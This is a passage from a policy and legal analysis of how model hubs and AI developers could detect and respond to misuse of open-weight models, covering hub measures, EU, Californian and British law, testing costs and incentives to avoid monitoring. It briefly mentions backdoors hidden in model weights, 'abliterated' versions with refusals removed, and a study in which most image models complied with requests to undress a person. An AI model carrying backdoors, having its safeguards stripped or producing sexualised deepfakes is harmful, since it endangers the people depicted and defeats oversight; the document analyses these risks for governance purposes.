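Hubs have several measures short of deleting a model. Each needs different information, and copies elsewhere weaken all of them.

| Measure | What the hub must know | How copies elsewhere weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | What is in the file | Other sites may not scan |
| Required model card | Whether a description exists; its truth is harder to check | People who repost a model can leave out the warnings |
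| Gated download | Who is asking, or at least an email address | One approved person can repost the file without a gate |
| Notice and removal | Which file is at fault, and why | Copies stay up under other names |
| Label of descent | The parent model | The family tree ends at the edge of the site |
| Passing on reports | The complaint and the parent model | Complaints about a copy go to whoever hosts it |

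Malware scanning is the simplest thing to ask of these sites. Files in some model formats can run hidden code on the computer that opens them, so Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and promotes a safer format that stores only data. The scan does not examine how the model behaves, and Casper and colleagues warn that anyone in a long chain of modifications can add a backdoor, a harmful behaviour hidden in the weights. Processing strangers' files also puts the host at risk. Gil (2026) reported in *Hugging Face* that the July break-in at the company began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in its data-processing system.

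A model card is the description on a model's page. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words, and a derivative's card tended to be shorter and more formulaic than its parent's. A hub could easily reject uploads without a card, but many uploaders would fill the space with generated text. A few compulsory questions would help more, such as whether the model depicts a real person and whether the uploader removed its safeguards. A false answer would give the hub a clear reason to remove the model without having to prove what it was for.

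Some models are gated, which means people must accept terms and share their contact details before they can download them. Hugging Face lets the uploader decide whether to gate a model. Gorwa and Veale point out that hubs do not verify the contact details, and suggest that the gate may be "friction theatre" more than a real obstacle to abuse. Z.ai's original GLM-5.3 has no gate, though one of the abliterated versions does. The most practical benefit of a gate is that it gives the developer a list of addresses for sending warnings.

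Notice and removal begins when somebody complains. The hub can calculate a fingerprint of the offending file and block exact copies, but compressing the model changes the fingerprint. Many complaints will also be hard to judge. Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs" that list what complainants should submit. For the dosing derivative, the list might include the exact file, the prompt and settings, the number of attempts and the share of wrong doses. The hub's staff could then repeat the test in an afternoon rather than rely on a screenshot.

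A hub can do more with a single complaint when uploaders declare which model theirs is derived from. Laufer and colleagues used these declarations on Hugging Face to trace 146 derivatives of one IBM model over five generations. If IBM found a serious flaw, the hub could put a warning on all 146 pages at once. When somebody reports a wrong dose from the programmer's derivative, the hub can also look up the declared parent, GLM-5, and forward the report to Z.ai. That could start Z.ai's reporting period under the EU's code of practice months before a journalist finds the case.

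Forwarding such reports is probably the best new duty to give hubs. A hub would only have to send a message when a complaint arrives, which would leave a record for inspectors. Neither the hub nor the developer would have to monitor anyone. Tse and colleagues cite a Chinese standards body, TC260, that recommends closer cooperation between developers and open-source communities on disclosing risks and preventing misuse. The duty would not help if an uploader didn't name the parent model, and someone with a dubious model may well leave it out. A hub could reduce that problem by comparing the most popular models that have no declared parent with well-known originals.

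### What the law requires of hubs

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting site from liability for illegal material its users upload, as long as the host does not know about it. Once the host has actual knowledge, it must quickly remove the material or block access. Every host must let people submit notices of illegal material electronically. A notice gives the host actual knowledge if it is precise enough for a diligent host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The Act does not allow governments to impose a general duty to monitor uploads, and a host does not lose its protection by searching for illegal material voluntarily.

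These rules suit a hub fairly well when the problem is obvious, such as a model advertised for making fake nudes of a named actress, but less well when somebody has to test the model. Gorwa and Veale doubt that evidence requiring scientific analysis would normally give a host actual knowledge, yet complaints about models will often depend on such evidence. The Act also covers only illegal material, and removing a model's refusals is not in itself illegal. The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Hugging Face probably had fewer.

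California's AB 853, the 2025 law that postponed the state's AI Transparency Act, also sets a rule specifically for hubs. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers AI systems for download must not knowingly make available one that does not put the required hidden mark in its output. The rule does not affect text models such as GLM-5.

The word "knowingly" makes the duty workable, because a hub doesn't have to test every upload. How the duty applies to a file of weights is less clear, because the marking code is usually separate. On a strict reading, few open image models would comply if their weights were downloaded without that code. A regulator could sensibly treat a model as compliant if its official package includes the marking code, and penalize only hubs that keep offering versions advertised as mark-free.

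British law on child abuse images comes closest to treating a model as contraband. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers data that can be converted into an indecent image that looks like a photograph of a child, and Gorwa and Veale think that some generative models would meet this definition. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" for producing such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. A host that did not know about the file is protected if it removes the file promptly after finding out.

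The phrase "made or adapted" is again a test of purpose, so a general image model remains legal even if somebody could misuse it. That limit is reasonable for a serious crime, but it means a hub needs to recognise purpose-built models, which their uploaders have good reason to disguise.

A law can also lead a hub to withdraw from a country. Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025 because of the cost of complying with the Online Safety Act, which places wider duties on websites. British users could still get many of the same models from other sites, or from Civitai itself by hiding their location.

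### Checking downloaders and testing uploads

Some proposals would make hubs behave more like API providers. For example, the framework that Z.ai helped to write makes distribution platforms partly responsible for vetting customers. A hub could ask for identity documents before every download, but unlike an API provider, it would not see later prompts that might reveal misuse. Someone who downloaded the file could also repost it, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. At least one model marketplace, Shoggoth, uses peer-to-peer file sharing to prevent moderation.

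Checking everyone would burden students and hobbyists without stopping anyone determined. Checks make more sense during a staged release to a few dozen known organisations, because fewer people could be responsible for a leak.

Testing every upload for dangerous abilities would be expensive. Hugging Face had about 300,000 models in August 2023 and 1.86 million roughly two years later, so users added more than 2,000 a day on average. If a simple automated test cost $100 in computing time, testing every new model would cost more than $70 million a year. A serious test, in which experts retrain the model, would cost far more.

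Testing every copy of a model would mostly waste money. A compressed copy of GLM-5.3 can do roughly what GLM-5.3 can do, so a hub would learn almost nothing new from testing it. A hub could instead require the developer's own test report before it hosts a new model near the frontier, and test only popular derivatives whose makers claim new abilities in a dangerous field. It can check that a report exists, even if it cannot judge every result. Gorwa and Veale think that hubs will need outside help with such analysis, because most are small. Hugging Face has less of that excuse since the chipmaker Nvidia bought it.

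Testing whether a model can produce child abuse images can be a crime, because a successful test creates an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) calls for independent auditing before and after a model's launch. A hosting site could rely on an approved tester's result instead of running the test itself.

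### Sites that run the models

Hubs increasingly run models as well as store them. Hugging Face hosts applications called Spaces, many of which let visitors use a model in a browser. Civitai generates images on its own site. In these cases the company can block prompts, as an API provider can.

AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined how Hugging Face used this ability. The researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and monitored visitors' requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. About 6.7% targeted a minor. The researchers also reviewed nearly 500 other Spaces and found signs that 3% screened the resulting images. None screened the prompts or the pictures that users uploaded, according to a letter to the company from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

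In a separate test, the researchers asked leading image-editing models on the site to undress a computer-generated person, and Moon (2026) reported in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* that most complied. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) acknowledge in *Unmoderated by Design* that a language model did part of the judging and that they left out private and gated Spaces. The traffic figures cover image-editing tools, not Hugging Face as a whole. Even so, a site that bans these images and runs the software that makes them can reasonably be expected to screen the requests.

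Such a duty would make sense because the company can check prompts and images on its own computers and refuse to process them, and an inspector can submit artificial pictures to test whether it does. Filters will make mistakes, so users should be able to appeal. Civitai scans the images that users generate on its site, and users have complained that it removes legitimate work while missing worse material. The duty should be lighter when a business rents a private server from the hub to run its own model, because the hub is then acting as a cloud company and the business may have confidential data on the machine.

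It is also doubtful whether the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts covers these images. The Act protects a company that stores information its users provide. A picture that the company's own computer produced does not easily fit that description, although a court might treat it as the user's work.

Some services advertise that they run models without safeguards. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, and 10a Labs found that Venice had commissioned an uncensored one from a well-known hobbyist. Venice could screen prompts for a few serious crimes and still answer questions that other services refuse. But the commissioned model is also available for download, and other people have made 73 repackaged versions. A user whom Venice turned away could run one of those at home, with a good enough computer and the patience to set it up.

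## Does choosing not to see excuse a developer?

Z.ai cannot read what a clinic types into a downloaded copy of GLM-5 because it chose to publish the weights. An API provider with zero data retention cannot search last month's prompts because it agreed not to keep them. Both companies chose arrangements that leave them knowing less, and may gain customers as a result. If the law requires companies to report only what they know, they can reduce their obligations by arranging to know less. Better channels for complaints don't fully answer this objection, because a company that benefits from ignorance has little reason to build them.

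### When ignorance is cheaper

A company that cares only about money will look for misuse if

L + A < p × F

Here L is the cost of looking, A is the cost of acting on what the company finds, p is the chance that an authority penalises it for not looking, and F is the penalty. Looking can also have benefits that reduce L, such as exposing stolen payment cards.

Suppose an API provider would have to spend $2 million a year to search its traffic, and would find 40 serious incidents a year that each cost $50,000 to investigate and report. If the law covers only known incidents, the provider can save the full $4 million a year by not searching, without facing a penalty.

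Lawmakers have to penalize providers for not looking, because a higher fine for failing to report a known incident would make ignorance more attractive. If the provider mishandled two of its 40 reports and paid $1 million for each, looking would cost $6 million and not looking would still cost nothing.

| Rule | Chance of a penalty for not looking | Penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice if looking costs $4 million |
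|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report known incidents only | 0% | None | $0 | Not looking |
| Duty to look, with regular inspections | 30% | $20 million | $6 million | Looking |
| Duty to look, with rare inspections | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | Not looking |
| Penalty for deliberately avoiding knowledge | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | Not looking |
| The same, with a larger penalty | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | Looking |

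The chance of a penalty is lower in the last two rows because an authority would have to prove why the company didn't look. To enforce a duty to look, an inspector only has to ask for the search procedure and its results.

An open-weight developer could look for incidents much more cheaply. Reading complaints, watching public forums and testing a few popular derivatives might cost $300,000 and turn up two incidents, bringing the total to $400,000. With a $20 million fine, the search would be worthwhile if the chance of being fined were above 2%. But it would find far less, and Z.ai could not see prompts on other people's computers however large the fine.

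Practitioners at the workshops held by Rao and colleagues described similar incentives. They mentioned a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said that customers have to want monitoring before anyone will pay for it. Some suggested that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. These are opinions, and the large API providers do monitor without a general legal duty, presumably because abuse also harms their business, but the incentive is weakest where misuse does not harm the developer's business.

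### Wilful blindness

American courts sometimes treat people who avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. The leading case is Global-Tech v. SEB, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. According to the decision, a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by its French competitor SEB and copied everything except its appearance. The fryer was a model for a foreign market and carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that its fryer was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying its fryers to an American company.

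The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Knowing of a risk and doing nothing about it is therefore not enough. A jury could find that Pentalpha's conduct met both requirements.

Suppose an API provider's classifier flags one customer forty times in a week for writing malware, and a manager responds by switching off alerts for that account. The manager believes the customer is probably writing malware and has acted to avoid confirming it, so a court could find wilful blindness. A court would have no such grounds against a provider that gives a hospital zero data retention from the first day, because that provider has no reason to suspect the hospital and is giving up the records to protect patients.

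Publishing weights is harder to classify. Z.ai must have expected somebody to misuse GLM-5, and it deliberately gave up the ability to see how people used the published copies. But nobody had misused those copies yet, so Z.ai was not avoiding an existing fact, and it had other reasons to publish. The doctrine fits a developer's conduct after release better. If complaints about drug doses began to arrive and Z.ai told its staff to stop opening them, that would resemble the self-blinding that export officials forbid.

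Wilful blindness therefore covers only part of the problem. A developer that never sets up an address for complaints, and never considers whether it needs one, has not deliberately avoided knowledge. The doctrine also helps only where another law already requires proof of knowledge, and courts have yet to decide whether a wilfully blind developer counts as "aware" under an AI incident law.

### The duty to warn after a sale

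Product liability law can apply to companies that were merely careless about discovering a danger. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published by the American Law Institute in 1998, describes when a seller must warn people about a danger after the sale. The Restatement is a summary of the law by legal experts and does not bind courts, but most American states now recognise some version of this duty.

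In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the federal district court in New Hampshire quoted the section's four conditions. All four must hold, and they apply differently to the two kinds of developer.

| Condition | API provider | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows or reasonably should know of a substantial risk of harm | Logs, complaints and its own tests could all show this | Public reports, complaints and its own tests could show this |
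| The seller can identify the people to warn and reasonably assume they are unaware of the risk | It knows its account holders, but often not their users | It may know large hosts and business partners, but few other users |
| A warning can reach them, and they can act on it | Yes, by email | A public notice reaches some of them, and those can replace the model |
| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning | Usually, for a serious fault, because an email costs little | Usually for a public notice, but seldom for tracing every copy |

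In the New Hampshire case, Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently did not pass the information on within the company. Textron could easily have found the owner of the car Jenks fell from, a dealer that used to ask the company for replacement dashboard stickers. The court allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether Textron was liable.

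The phrase "reasonably should know" matters most for developers that choose not to look. If dozens of people had complained publicly that GLM-5 misread decimal points, Z.ai could not defend itself by saying that its staff had not read the complaints. Nor could an API provider use zero data retention as an excuse if its own tests would have revealed the fault. Both defenses would fail even without proof that the company meant to stay ignorant.

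The second condition, however, favours companies that keep no list of users. A developer that invites business users to join a mailing list for security notices has people it must warn, while one that never offers a list may have none. Courts could reduce this advantage by counting the hub and the large hosts among those to be warned, since the developer can always find them. American law is also unsettled on whether an AI model is a "product". It is easier to argue that the dosing firm's finished software is one than that a file of weights is.

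### When customers do the harm

Victims may also try to hold a supplier responsible for its customers' wrongdoing. The Supreme Court has rejected such claims in three recent cases where the supplier knew that some customers were breaking the law.

After an Islamic State attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their platforms, and the family argued that the companies had done too little to remove those users. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting the attack. The companies had treated the group like their billion-plus other users, in a way that was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent".

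The family could not identify any duty to cut off customers who use a service for crime, though the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that such a duty might exist in some situations. The Court also said that a supplier might be liable for selling especially dangerous goods, and gave the example of a distributor that mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation.

Two years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico argued that seven American gun makers had not taken reasonable care to keep their guns from drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from many lawsuits, and Mexico tried to get around it by alleging that the makers had aided illegal sales. The Court unanimously ruled against Mexico, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* reports. The justices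 had little doubt that the makers knew some sales were illegal. But Mexico had not identified any particular sale, and the makers sold to distributors they did not control, who then sold to dealers. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers could find out which dealers were supplying the cartels.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the supplier had much more specific information. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to copy music illegally. Sony pointed out that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement the notices identified.

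A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Court reversed the finding of liability in March 2026. It held that a service provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if the provider intended its service to be used for infringement, as shown by encouraging infringement or tailoring the service to it. A provider is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little to stop it.

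Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. A notice identified the connection used, but not the person in the household or coffee shop who had used it, so she thought the music companies could not show that Cox intended to help a particular infringer. But she objected that the majority had removed an incentive that Congress created in 1998, when it protected internet providers from liability if they had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Providers that face no liability don't need that protection, so in the inequality, the expected penalty for ignoring the notices has fallen almost to zero.

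An API provider often knows more than Cox did, since it may have the account, the request and the answer. Its own model also wrote the answer, whereas Cox only carried other people's data. If the provider's staff confirmed that a customer was building ransomware and kept serving that customer, a court might find that the provider had intended to help. Sotomayor describes a common-law rule that someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will use it to shoot a person, can be liable for the shooting. An open-weight developer is more like the gun makers, because its model passes through hubs and modifiers that the developer does not control. The morphine example leaves some doubt about models with very dangerous abilities, but that distributor knew its customer and how much morphine it was sending.

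Jackson warned in the Twitter case that its principles might not carry over to other contexts, and AI may be one of them. In any event, the three cases concern when a supplier shares the blame for somebody else's wrong. They do not prevent legislators from requiring companies to look for misuse and setting fines for those that don't.

### Reporting what you find or having to search

American law takes opposite approaches to child abuse images and money laundering. An online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse. A large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. But the statute expressly does not require a service to monitor its users or search for such material.

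The main justification for not requiring companies to search messages is constitutional. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, and if Congress ordered companies to search everyone's messages, courts might treat the companies as government agents. Prosecutors could then lose evidence that a company had found without a warrant. A company that searches voluntarily usually avoids this problem.

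Many companies do search, but the number of reports they file varies widely. In 2023 Facebook sent NCMEC more than 17 million reports and Apple sent 267. The two companies run different services, so the gap does not measure how much abuse each one missed. But the law let Apple choose whether to check photos that users uploaded to its cloud storage, and Apple announced a plan to do so in 2021 but dropped it after privacy advocates objected.

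Banks cannot legally choose not to look. The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations require a bank to check who its customers are, monitor their accounts and report a transaction if it knows, suspects or "has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime. A bank can break these rules by failing to look, even if nobody launders any money. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in total. For more than six years, it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored while its managers kept the compliance budget from growing, evidently because they thought monitoring cost too much.

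Several features of banking justify this heavier duty. Laundering seldom has a victim who will complain, so the authorities would hear little if banks only passed on complaints. Banks already need records of every payment to run their accounts, and governments license and inspect them. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in their bank records. But the duty also produces far more reports than investigators can examine one by one. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023.

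Fraud committed with a model may leave a victim who never learns that a model was involved, which is a reason to search prompts. But a conversation about an illness or a failing marriage reveals much more than a payment does, and a court might well refuse to treat it like a bank record. The case for compulsory searches is therefore strongest for specialised services, such as help with authorised cyberattacks, whose few customers have agreed to monitoring. It is also fairly strong for public sources that an open-weight developer can read, such as forums and published derivatives of its model, because checking them does not expose private conversations.

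### Good reasons not to look

Doctors and lawyers have duties of confidentiality that still apply when a software supplier wants to check for abuse. European data protection law also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. An API provider that stored every prompt indefinitely in case it later proved useful would have trouble complying.

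Any stored record can also be used for another purpose. In May 2025 a court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no records of their conversations to preserve. Hackers and governments may want such records too. Someone who expects the police to read a question about drugs or abortion may not ask it, even if the answer would have kept them safe.

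Incident reports create a similar risk on a smaller scale. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user, even if the report doesn't name them. A duty to look should therefore come with limits on what the provider may share as well as what it may read.

Developers also have reasons other than avoiding duties to publish weights. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI models need. Elsewhere, an organisation must usually send its data abroad or run a smaller downloaded model on ordinary servers. The downloaded model keeps the data private for the same reason that the developer cannot monitor its use, so letting the developer monitor it would remove much of the benefit.

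Gomes suggests that governments could subsidise access to monitored cloud services, so that more activity stays where somebody can audit it. That would help organisations that want computing power, but not those that want privacy from the cloud company. Gomes also proposes chips that can prove which workloads they have run. Such chips might one day allow some checks without a central store of prompts, but the processors already in use would be hard to replace.

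### Could a regulator tell the difference?

A regulator cannot tell from an empty log why a company emptied it, so it should look at what the company kept. If an API provider says it deletes abuse alerts to protect privacy but keeps the same customers' prompts to train its next model, privacy is a poor explanation. Timing can also be evidence, since a deletion policy that predates any complaint is easier to defend than one adopted the week after the company's reviewers found a serious problem. Internal messages may establish the motive, as they often do in fraud cases, although a careful company will not put a bad motive in writing.

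Motives will often be mixed. When Apple dropped its plan to check photos, it protected its users' privacy and spared itself the work of reviewing and reporting whatever it would have found. Business customers who objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule may have cared about confidentiality, and Anthropic cared about keeping them. Requiring a regulator to identify the main motive in such cases would produce long disputes and few penalties.

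It would be easier to ask what the company's choice prevented it from knowing. A provider with zero data retention cannot reread a prompt from last month, but it can still run a classifier as the prompt comes in, answer a complaint from a clinic and test the model for errors in drug doses. Z.ai has never seen the clinic's prompts because it published the weights, but it can still read its mail and look into a derivative with a million downloads. An inspector can check whether a company did these things without deciding whether it was sincere about privacy.

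This approach does not deal with a developer that publishes its weights mainly because a monitored API would bring more duties. After publication, that developer can truthfully say it cannot see the prompts. A regulator could instead require every developer of a very capable model to explain before release how it will learn of accidents afterwards, and later check whether the developer did so. The developer would then gain less by publishing its weights to avoid duties, since it would still have to pay for any searches it could still make.
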